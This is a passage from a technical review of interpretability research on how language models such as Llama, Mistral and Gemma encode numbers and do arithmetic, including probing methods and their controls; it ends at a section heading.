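Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues consider this view incomplete in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, without extra training, on all four basic operations. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to some problems, rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

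Researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time in Llama 3 8B with those from another problem to see which components affect the answer. A few attention heads (the separate units within attention) copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 onward, the MLPs at that position produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

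The rules can be specific. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range, so it contributes to the answer for 226 − 68 = 158. If another neuron promotes results that end in 8, the two together favour 158, 168 and 178, and a third neuron for results from 140 to 165 would leave only 158. The overlapping ranges together act as an estimate of the result, so no single neuron needs to hold one.

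Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one of them. A neuron matched a rule if there was enough overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the rule covered. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than it fell on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems, partly because other rules supported the same answer.

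In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had expected the model to fail where too few rules applied. For the incorrect answers, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. Errors therefore seem to come from rules that respond too weakly, or not at all, in cases they should cover.

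In the published intermediate versions of Pythia 6.9B, the same rules appeared gradually over training and accounted for most of the arithmetic performance throughout, so they were not left over from an early method that a better one later replaced. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every version tested. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the list of rules, so it may reflect human ideas of what a neuron should do. They also note that models with one token per digit might work differently.

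### An addition mechanism that also handles months

Feucht and colleagues at Goodfire found a more compact mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's representations of the months form a circle with 12 positions, but it handles months by ordinary addition instead of adding on that circle. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Accuracy remained high when they set all the other neurons in the layer to zero.

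The 28 neurons fall into groups according to the period at which their activity repeats. They show the same periodic patterns for plain addition, hours, months and weekdays, although the patterns are harder to see in tasks with few possible results. The neurons that do not contribute to the month and weekday tasks have long periods, which are unnecessary for small sums.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes addition as several small additions done in parallel. For 6 + 8, the model gets remainders of 0 for period 2, 4 for period 5 and 4 for period 10, which fit 4, 14, 24 and so on. A period of 20 narrows these to 14, 34, 54 and so on, and a period of 50 leaves only 14 among the numbers below 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives this as an example of parallel computations that are ambiguous alone but together point to one answer.

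In principle, the circle with period 100 would be enough for any sum below 100, making the shorter periods redundant. Goodfire calls their purpose an open question but suggests that they make up for the imprecision of large circles. This explanation matches the estimate-plus-remainder rule, with the long period supplying the estimate.

The model is unreliable on such questions despite the shared mechanism. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a personal write-up, reports a check in which Llama 3.1 8B scored 69% on weekdays and 72% on months. Goodfire calls its account of the circles incomplete because the researchers had to enlarge the circles so much to change an answer.

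### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron active for even results can be described as a wave with period 2, and one active for results between 150 and 180 acts like the peak of a slow wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who proposed that models add by combining helices, also fitted the activity of individual neurons in GPT-J with a few waves. Anthropic's features for approximate sums and last digits also resemble the rules of Nikankin and colleagues.

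Describing a feature as a sum of waves is informative only when a few waves suffice, because any pattern over a thousand numbers can be built from enough of them. Some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, can't be described with just a few waves. They are closer to the digit-specific circuits that Baeumel and colleagues found.

Studies disagree about where models compute the remainder. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* attributes this mainly to attention, while both studies of Llama models found neurons that compute it and attention that mostly copies information. The disagreement could come from differences between the models or from GPT-2 XL's extra training. The filters also show only which components write the remainder into the state that produces the answer, so attention could be copying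 remainders that neurons computed at earlier positions. Anthropic's graphs cannot settle this because they leave the attention patterns unexplained.

Feucht and colleagues report 28 neurons in one layer, against about 200 in each of 16 layers for Nikankin and colleagues. These counts look harder to reconcile, but they come from different tests. Feucht and colleagues reduced a single layer and left the others intact, so later layers could still turn the sum into a token or make up for what was missing. Nikankin and colleagues reduced all 16 layers at once. A small module for the sum, followed by many neurons that promote particular answers, would fit both results.

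Whether this is an algorithm depends on how consistently it works across pairs of numbers. A mechanism that adds remainders on circles should treat 36 + 59 and 46 + 59 alike, while a collection of separate rules can have gaps at particular pairs. The weak or missing responses that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B suggest such gaps. The reuse of the same neurons for months and weekdays suggests an algorithm, at least for small sums. We can infer little from that reuse about multiplication or division, where roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are specific to it.

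## How much of a long number one token position holds

Most of the sums in these experiments fit into a single token in the Llama models. A longer number spans several tokens, and each token position may hold only some of the number's digits. Researchers have measured how many earlier digits reach the last token of a number in the prompt, and how many digits of an answer a model has computed before it writes the first one.

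### Reading a long number from its last token

Štefánik and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.2 1B, which reads up to three digits per token. They took BBC news texts published after the model's training data ended and replaced the numbers with ones two to six tokens long. They then used their wave-based probes to recover every token of a number from the hidden state at its last token.

Llama 3 splits the 18-digit number 375412906118250663 into 375, 412, 906, 118, 250 and 663. The probes recovered the second-to-last token, here 250, with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and it was close to zero for the token five places before the last, here 375.

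The lost digits are therefore the leading ones, which matter most for the number's size. The last two tokens in this example give the remainder after division by a million, so the state at 663 holds that remainder exactly but not the beginning of the number. The state may still carry the number's length, which these probes did not measure.

The researchers got a different result with TunedLens, a general tool for reading hidden states. For each layer, TunedLens learns to transform the state so that the model's own output step can predict the next token from it. With this tool, they could sometimes recover ordinary words from five tokens back, but they could recover number tokens from at most two tokens back, and only with 50% accuracy. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model loses digits sooner than words.

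Štefánik and colleagues conclude that TunedLens is inefficient for numbers. The wave-based probe learns its weights from examples of numbers, while TunedLens relies on the output step, which is trained to predict the next token rather than recall previous ones. TunedLens's low score is therefore weak evidence that the digits are missing. The probe's score for the fifth token back is also only a lower bound.

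Even if the state at 663 lacks 375, the model hasn't lost that part of the number, because attention at any later position can copy it directly from the state at 375. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that when Mistral 7B added numbers, each digit's own position supplied that digit to the sum.

### A number that fades across layers

A number can also become harder to read at its own position as the model processes it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences of 29 numbers, each a single token, and had it predict the thirtieth. Neighbouring numbers differed by random values from −9 to 9, excluding 0. Partway through, the same differences repeated in the same order from a new starting point.

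One sequence contains 411, 417 and 409 in its first half and ends with 444 and 450. The sequence rises by 6 from 411 to 417, then falls by 8 to 409. It also rises by 6 from 444 to 450, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442.

Over 10,000 sequences, the model's predictions had an R² of 0.996 but were off by 4.27 on average, only slightly better than the average error of about 5 from repeating the last number. The model's average error probably combines many exact answers with some large errors. For their interventions, the researchers used 100 sequences that the model had continued correctly.

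Chowdhury and colleagues fitted linear probes for the difference of −8 at the position of 409, and for the final number at the position of 450. The difference became readable after layer 7, with an R² above 0.8, and remained fairly stable up to layer 16. The final number became steadily less readable after layer 8. They suggest that its representation becomes mixed with other information from the context.

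Some of the fading may come from the probes. Each fitted 4,096 weights to only 4,500 training examples, with no penalty for large weights, so a little extra noise in the states could have caused large errors. The number may also remain in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, since Štefánik and colleagues' wave-based probes read numbers accurately in the middle layers of other Llama 3 models.

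The model still uses the final number. Chowdhury and colleagues measured which positions the model's attention copies from just before it answers, and how much this copying affects the answer. The position of 450 was among the five most important, as were those of 417 and 409.

They also tested whether the model retrieves the −8 from its original position. They ran the model on a sequence of only 100s, but inserted the original run's states at 409, along with the signals that determine where the final position attends. The probability of 92, which is 100 − 8, rose sharply when the replacement started at layer 14 or later. Linear probes had found no sign of this difference at the position of 450. The model thus seems to store the difference where it was computed and retrieve it from 15 numbers back.

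### Digits of an answer before the model writes it

*Future Lens* (2023) found that a single hidden state also contains some information about the tokens after the next one. This information was easiest to read in the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read in the last layer.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested whether the digits of a three-digit sum could be read from the model's state just before the answer. They trained a linear probe for each digit at each layer on 4,500 additions, such as 147 + 255 = 402, and tested it on 500 others. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less accurately. For the units digit, their accuracy was below 24% at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama 3 8B, the probes read all three digits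 accurately, because the model has to write 402 as one token.

When a model writes three digits as one token, it may still assemble them only in its later layers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* found that clusters for the hundreds digit of a sum were distinct at layer 25 but not at layer 15.

Mistral and Gemma wrote the units digit correctly in 95% and 98% of the sums, although the probes could barely read it beforehand. The models presumably compute it later, when they have to write it. This delay can make the hundreds digit wrong, because a carry from the units can affect the hundreds.

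### Carrying with one digit of lookahead

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer starts with 4. The units add up to 12 and carry 1 to the tens, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and carries 1 to the hundreds. If a model uses only the hundreds and tens digits to compute the first digit of the answer, it doesn't have enough information to choose between 3 and 4. Those digits are enough for 147 + 293, because the tens add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are.

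Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look ahead by exactly one digit. When k numbers are added, the units can pass on at most

c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the digits in the tens column add up to t, the carry into the hundreds is either

⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋

If the two values are the same, the tens alone determine the carry. If they differ, the proposed rule picks one at random.

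To test the rule, the researchers wrote 100 additions of each of five kinds. The table shows how often the models got the hundreds digit right.

| Sum of the tens digits | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | no | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Below 9 | yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Above 9 | no | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
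| Exactly 9 | yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | no | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

As the rule predicts, Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their errors when the tens digits added up to 9. But in these cases they still did better than the 50% expected from random guessing, both with and without a carry from the units, so a fixed preference for one answer can't explain their success. Their states must contain some information about the units, but not enough to determine the carry reliably.

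The rule becomes less reliable as more numbers are added, because the carry can take more values. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, which alone would give a carry of 2. But the units digits add up to 21 and carry 2 into the tens, which raises the total to 30 and the carry to 3. A model using only the tens digits could not determine whether the answer starts with 8 or 9.

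If the digits are random, the last digit of a column's sum is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. The carry is uncertain when this last digit is one of the c_max highest, which has a probability of c_max/10. With random guessing in those cases, the first digit is right with probability

1 − c_max / 20

The table compares how often the models got the first digit right after seeing one worked example with a corrected version of Baeumel and colleagues' predictions. Their original predictions are up to about 3 percentage points higher because they assumed that all column sums are equally likely, although two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways and to 0 in only one.

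| Numbers added | Uncertain carries | Predicted accuracy | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

The rule matches the results only approximately, though Baeumel and colleagues describe the match as precise. Gemma does better than the rule predicts in every row, while Mistral does worse from four numbers on. The rule also cannot explain errors in the units digit, which needs no lookahead because nothing is carried into it. With four numbers, Mistral got the units digit right only 66% of the time and Gemma 73%. Adding more numbers must therefore cause difficulties besides uncertain carries.

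Llama 3 8B had no trouble with three-digit sums, but it showed a similar limit when the answer took two tokens. It did well on sums like 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156, where a carry from the hundreds changes the last digit of the first token, 223. Its accuracy on that digit dropped sharply on 100 sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where the carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, whose digits add up to 9. The model therefore seems to look only one digit beyond the token it is writing, rather than a whole token. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

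Better access to the last digit would not by itself enable a model to solve long additions. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), extra training on numerical information made the last digit of a sum easy to read from the model's state at the answer, but accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits.

### The first and last digits of products

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found a similar contrast in multiplication. They tested Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B on products of numbers with two to five digits. They ran each problem repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measured the models' confidence in the correct digit.

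For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both Llama 2 models confidently gave the correct first digit, 2. In written multiplication, this digit comes last, after all the carries. But an estimate is enough to find it. Rounding the factors gives

600 × 400 = 240,000

which is 3.4% too high but also starts with 2. In fact, any estimate from 200,000 to 299,999 would do, so it could be almost 14% too low or 29% too high.

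Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably round in this way, although they did not look for such a step in the hidden states. Rounding to one digit sometimes gives the wrong first digit. For example, 648 × 348 = 225,504, but the rounded product is 600 × 300 = 180,000. A model with a more precise estimate of the size would get the first digit right here too.

The last digit should be easier, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For 592 × 392, the last digit is 4, because 2 × 2 = 4. But the Llama 2 models produced this 4 in only about 20% of runs. The table shows the average confidence in the correct digit over ten products of two five-digit numbers. For the last column, the researchers supplied all the earlier digits of the answer.

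| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the others supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Limited lookahead cannot explain the low confidence in the last digit, since no digits come after it. Supplying the correct earlier digits helps, which is also odd because calculating the last digit doesn't require them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that wrong digits change a model's internal state in a way that makes further errors more likely.

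The models may fail partly because they misjudge the length of the answer. When the Llama 2 models had to produce the sixth digit of 232,064, they most often produced the marker that ends the answer, one digit too early. Their low score on that digit therefore doesn't only reflect a failure to multiply 2 by 2. Supplying the correct earlier digits may help partly by showing how much of the answer is already written.

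A model's hidden states can contain the whole of a smaller product before the model writes it. Štefánik and colleagues read products from 0 to 999, each of which the models write as one token, from hidden states with over 80% accuracy.

### Forecasts before the model writes them

A model forecasting the next number in a series may have no exact calculation to carry out, but it still has to determine the number's size. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* tested whether the forecast can be predicted from the model's state before it writes any digits. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, which writes one digit per token. Its first token is the same for 375.2 and 37.52, and the order of magnitude depends on where it later places the decimal point.

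The researchers gave the model series of 3 to 40 numbers, each followed by a comma, and took the states at the final comma from the last eight layers. One part of their probe predicted the next number's order of magnitude, and the other estimated the number divided by that power of ten. The predicted order of magnitude was right more than 90% of the time across series of very different sizes. Some of this success is unsurprising, because the next number in a series is usually about the same size as the ones before it.

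To test finer detail, they used series with values between −1 and 1, written to four decimal places. They compared the probe's estimate with the model's greedy forecast, the number it writes when it always picks the most likely next token. The mean squared error was 0.015, or a typical error of about 0.12. For a forecast of 0.3752, the probe might return about 0.25 or 0.50. That is too imprecise to recover even the first decimal place reliably, although a few very poor estimates may account for much of the error. Using the average of the series as the estimate gave a typical error of about 0.25, so the state does add information about the forecast.

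The probe was more accurate when it predicted the average of 100 randomly sampled forecasts, with a typical error of about 0.08. The researchers suggest that the greedy forecast is harder to predict because the model writes it one digit at a time. If the model is almost equally likely to write 3 or 4 as the first decimal digit, for example, a tiny change in the probabilities can change the greedy forecast a lot but will hardly affect the average.

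The probe's design also affected its accuracy. An ordinary neural network trained on the same states had a mean squared error of 0.0255 for the greedy forecast, 70% higher than the two-part probe's.

Other probes were trained to predict how widely the model's forecasts would spread. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the sampled forecasts contained about 91%, so the states carry information about the model's uncertainty as well as its likely answer. On real data, such as birth statistics and passenger numbers, the intervals contained 88.5% when the probe was trained on other series from the same datasets. The figure fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series.

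These results have two possible explanations. The model might have already chosen a number at the final comma, or the state might just contain enough information about the series for the probe to make a similar forecast itself. The probe and the model's greedy forecasts predicted the true next value about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.065 and 0.067, which would be expected under either explanation. Changing the predicted size in the state and then checking what the model writes could help to distinguish them.

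## What a probe can and cannot show

Any probe with a high score, like the forecasting probe for Llama 2 7B, may have worked out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. If a probe recovers the last digit, concluding that the model encodes and uses that digit requires further assumptions. The probe must not have memorized the answers or worked them out from other information, and it must respond to the digit itself rather than to something correlated with it. The model must also use what the probe reads, which no probe score can show.

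### What the probe itself contributes

A flexible probe can learn a task while using little information from the model's states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's states. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags, which a probe can only learn by memorizing which tag belongs to which word. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

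For numbers, this control would assign each one a random digit, such as 2 for 375 and 8 for 376. Memorizing doesn't help a probe that is tested only on numbers it did not see in training, which is why Kadlčík and colleagues kept some numbers out of training entirely.

Testing a probe on held-out numbers is not enough when a model uses one token per digit. In Mistral 7B, 375 and 905 end in the same token, so a probe trained on 905 has already been trained on the last token of 375. Even in an untrained network with this tokenizer, a probe could probably recover the last digit at the last position. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful second control. It also helps interpret the first control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially in an untrained model, which means that this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the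 probe.

A probe can also compute an answer that the model has not. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* applied linear probes to the state of Llama 3.2 1B just before it writes a sum. Without the extra training on numerical information, the probes read the last digit of the first number with 87.0% accuracy and that of the second with 98.1%, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7%. The first two probes must both be right in at least 85% of cases, since 0.870 + 0.981 − 1 = 0.851. A larger probe could therefore add the two digits and give the last digit of the sum at least 85% of the time, even if the model had not computed it. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, although they also miss more of what the model encodes.

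### Baselines for partial codes

Many properties of a number are easy to guess. If numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 999, a probe that always answers "three digits" is right 90% of the time. For leading digits, Benford's law gives the share of each digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30.1% for 1. In the web documents that Cacioli counted, the shares were within one or two percentage points of this law.

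| Property | Numbers in the test | Best constant guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit count | 0 to 999, evenly drawn | three | 90% |
| Digit count | 1 to 999, as frequent as in web text | three | about 50% |
| Leading digit | 0 to 999, evenly drawn | any from 1 to 9 | 11.1% |
| Leading digit | following Benford's law | 1 | 30.1% |
| Last digit | 0 to 999, evenly drawn | any | 10% |

The second row follows from the power law that Cacioli fitted to the frequencies. In real text, the baseline for the last digit is probably above 10% too, because people often write round numbers.

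*Convergent Evolution* corrects for guessing with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here p is the probe's accuracy and q is the accuracy it would have if it gave each answer just as often but at random. Always answering "three digits" gives p = q = 0.9 and a κ of 0. A probe that gets the digit count right 95% of the time, and gives each answer as often as it is correct, has q = 0.9² + 0.09² + 0.01² = 0.818 and a κ of 0.73. For the last digit, the same 95% gives a κ of 0.94. A correction like this applies only to probe scores. A spike in a Fourier spectrum can't replace a probe score, because number frequencies alone produce such spikes.

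Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. On this measure, always answering "three" scores only a third. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) had models count brackets in program code, where a few counts were far more common than the rest, and found gaps of up to 0.55 between overall and balanced accuracy.

A probe for log-magnitude should be compared with a baseline that uses only the number's length. Yuchi and colleagues used the same number of pairs for each length from two to nine digits. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, digit count alone gives an R² of about 0.988. Their probe's R² of more than 0.998 is only about 0.01 higher, but that gain accounts for about five-sixths of the variation that length leaves unexplained.

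A probe can score well on one property by reading a code for another. Suppose a state held only a three-digit number's size, with a typical error of 9%. Rounding that estimate would give the right leading digit about 63% of the time, far above the 11% for guessing. So a probe that reads the leading digit with 60% accuracy is not evidence of a separate digit code. The last digit is a better test, because such a rough estimate contains almost no information about it.

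### Leaks from token count and position

In a fixed prompt such as "Which is larger, 375 or 912?", the first number always starts at the same position. If the model uses one token per digit, the position of the number's last token reveals its length, and hidden states usually contain some information about position. Llama 3 instead splits 4521, 45210 and 452103 into 452 followed by 1, 10 and 103, so the length of the second token is enough to distinguish numbers with four, five and six digits.

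Varying the text before the number makes position less informative. A more direct control is to shuffle the labels among numbers of the same length and retrain the probe. The shuffled labels still increase with the number of digits but no longer match the individual numbers. If the probe predicts them as accurately as the real labels, it detects only length. Zhu and colleagues used a similar control when they probed for a missing number with the same length as the numbers in the prompt.

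*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for position. Its probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer. States at some positions do so more often than others, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

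A parity probe could also succeed by recognizing individual tokens, such as those for 374 and 376, even if the model has no code for even numbers. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes a similar point about probes for grammatical category, which may be recognizing individual words. Testing a parity probe on numbers left out of its training rules this out for Llama 3, which has a separate token for each number up to 999.

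### Good fits that do not carry over

Cacioli's linear probe for log-magnitude had an R² of 1.0 at every layer because it had too few examples. He fitted it to 26 numbers, using hidden states with 4,096 entries each. With that many weights, a linear probe can almost always fit 26 values exactly, even random ones. The score therefore could not show which layer encoded size best, as Cacioli acknowledges. He also ran PCA, which doesn't use the numbers' values, on the 26 averaged states and found that their main direction of variation correlated with log-magnitude at more than 0.80. He could have tested the probe itself by fitting it to 25 of the numbers and predicting the last one.

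Yuchi and colleagues' probes passed a test on held-out numbers but failed when the notation changed. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on decimal notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. For numbers spanning eight orders of magnitude, these values correspond to typical errors by factors of roughly 30 and 75, which are far larger than the errors from simply counting digits.

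The probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on both notations did very well on both, but that doesn't prove the model has one code for size. Suppose Mistral encoded the size of decimals along one direction and the size of numbers in scientific notation along another, and the value along each direction stayed constant for numbers in the other notation. A probe that added the two directions would work for both notations. The failure of probes trained on one notation to transfer to the other is compatible with separate codes like these. It is also compatible with Yuchi and colleagues' explanation, that there is a shared code but the single-notation probes missed it because many other directions fitted their training data equally well.

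Codes can also be related without sharing directions. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that can read sums as text or from an image. They found directions that control the model's answer in each format. Directions taken from one format had only 53.2% as much effect in the other as the directions found for that format. Rotating and rescaling the directions raised this to 91.4%. The relative distances between numbers were therefore much the same in both formats, although the actual distances were about 0.65 times as large for images as for text.

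A change of context can hurt a probe's performance as much as a change of notation. Štefánik and colleagues tested all their probes on unseen numbers, but in Llama 3.2 1B the probes trained on arithmetic prompts still did poorly on ordinary text. Holding out numbers guards against memorization of those numbers, but guarding against a probe that depends on the wording requires holding out some contexts too. Štefánik and colleagues recommend training probes on natural text.

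### When a probe finds nothing

A low score may reflect a code that the probe cannot read, as when TunedLens missed parts of long numbers that a wave-based probe recovered. The probe may also be applied in the wrong place. Yuchi and colleagues used probes to estimate the sizes of two numbers, then compared the estimates to tell which number was larger. If the numbers were within about 15% of each other, this worked no better than guessing. But a classifier trained on the state at the end of the question did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven open models. Those models had apparently compared the numbers by then, even though the separate size estimates were too noisy to show it.

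Information that a probe barely detects can still affect a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision model to count up to ten objects. They took the model's internal state at one object in a two-object image and copied it into a run on a one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes could not accurately read the count from such states. The copied state probably held only a little information about the count, because on images with more objects, copying moved the answer in the right direction but often not to the right number.

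The best evidence that a layer is missing information comes from comparing it with another layer. If a probe reads the tens digit well at one layer but fails at the next, with the same numbers and the same amount of training, the failure suggests that the digit is missing there. A failure at every layer could just mean that the probe is unsuitable.

### Information that the model does not use

A linear classifier applied to Mistral 7B's internal states picked the larger of two numbers in different notations with 96.4% accuracy, while the model itself was right exactly half the time. Yuchi and colleagues' prompts included one worked example in which the second number was the correct answer, and Mistral then chose the second number almost every time. The model's states contained the comparison, but it hardly affected the answers. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that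 a state can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

Huang and Chang found that in the last layers of their vision model, probes read the count from the states at the objects with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those states no longer changed the answer. They suggest that attention had already passed the count to the position that produces the answer.

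Cacioli looked for a similar mismatch in language models. He shifted hidden states along the direction of his log-magnitude probe and measured how much this changed the models' choices between two quantities. His planned test used numerals, but these comparisons were too easy for the shifts to have a visible effect. He then ran an exploratory test with 200 prompts comparing expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". As a control, he shifted the states along ten random directions.

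| Model | Layer | Fit with logarithmic spacing | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | weaker | 4.1 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 23 | strongest | 1.2 times |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | weaker | 2.9 times |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | strongest | 2.3 times |

In Llama 3 8B, the shift at layer 5 changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, and larger shifts had larger effects. At layer 23, increasing the size of the shift made no difference. Cacioli gives the average effect there as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another, but only 1.1 fits the ratio of 1.2. He concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that perform the comparison. The contrast between layers is much weaker in Mistral, so this conclusion rests mainly on one model.

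The effect in early layers is fairly good evidence that Llama 3 8B uses size when it compares numbers. The weak effect in later layers is harder to interpret. Cacioli tested only one direction, taken from the probe that fitted 26 numbers perfectly, and other directions would have fitted them equally well. Later layers may also spread size over several directions or use it non-linearly. He points out that adding to a direction tests whether it can change the answer, not whether the model needs it.

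### Why a linear edit can miss

Researchers often test a probe's direction by removing it from the state. Jiang showed that this usually leaves the information in place. In his example, a state stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy ruins the probe, but a new probe can read the second. The model's answers get worse if it relies on the first copy and don't change if it relies on the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the state still contains it.

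He tested this on small networks that tracked either the parity of a string of bits or the depth of nested brackets. After he removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe did as well as the original in every case he checked. In one network, its accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 for the original. He then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task when he did this, but less than 3% when he removed the same number of random directions. One of them, a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, had lost only 0.02% on parity when he removed a single direction. The method does not remove any non-linear code.

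An edit can also seem to have no effect because researchers measure the wrong output. Juan and colleagues studied Gemma 4 12B just before it writes a two-digit answer and found 22 directions that largely control that answer. Nine of them affect the digit about to be written. The other 13 also carry the number. Using those 13, the researchers identified an unseen value among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% with shuffled labels. Thirteen random directions reached 38.3%, so they are a much stricter baseline than chance.

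The model used the information in these 13 directions, although one result made it look unused. When the researchers replaced only these directions with those from another sum, the model gave the other sum's answer in just 3% to 6% of cases. When the two answers shared their first digit, as 52 and 57 do, the edit kept that digit and changed the second as predicted in 77.6% of cases. The directions held the second digit until the model produced it, which fits the one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues had proposed.

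Results from one model may not hold for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions that best matched periodic features accounted for 84% of the effect of editing the full set. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 best matches accounted for only 23%, so a test limited to periodic features would have missed most of the number encoding.

A successful edit also needs a control. Jiang cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the output as intended, but through a pathway the model does not normally use. Very strong edits, such as the one Levy and Geva used to move a digit to the opposite side of its circle, are more open to this objection.

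### A test for a claimed partial code

To support the claim that a model's state at the end of a three-digit number carries the last digit and nothing else about the number, researchers would need to try decoding all three digits with the same kind of probe and succeed only with the last. They would also need to show that this kind of probe can decode the other two digits somewhere else, such as at another layer.

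The test should cover all numbers from 100 to 999, which have the same length, so that the probe cannot use length as a clue. Some numbers, and some of the sentences around them, should appear only in the test. If the claim extends to number words or scientific notation, those need separate tests. For the last digit, the probe should beat random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. It should also beat the same probe trained on shuffled labels and, if the last digit is a separate token, one trained on an untrained copy of the model.

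The claim then predicts the result of an intervention. Suppose the model answers "375 + 0 =" with 375, and researchers replace the state at the end of 375 with the one from a run on 912:

| Answer after the replacement | What follows |
|---|---|
| 372 | The model takes the last digit, and only that digit, from this state |
| 912 | The state carries the whole number, so the claim is false |
| 375 | The answer does not depend on this state, so the model does not use the code here |

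Even if the model answers 372, the state may also hold the other digits while the model takes them from elsewhere, so the probes for those digits are still necessary. Researchers can test the probe's own directions by replacing only those and comparing the effect with that of replacing the same number of random directions. They should repeat this over many pairs of numbers and count how often the whole answer matches the prediction, a measure that *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) calls interchange intervention accuracy. If replacing the probe's directions has no effect but replacing the whole state does, researchers can remove those directions and train a new probe to check whether the digit is also stored elsewhere in the state.

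## Which digits go wrong in models' answers

A model's wrong answers can also show which part of a number it has lost. Researchers can study these answers without access to hidden states, so they can also use them as evidence about closed models such as GPT-5.

### What each code predicts

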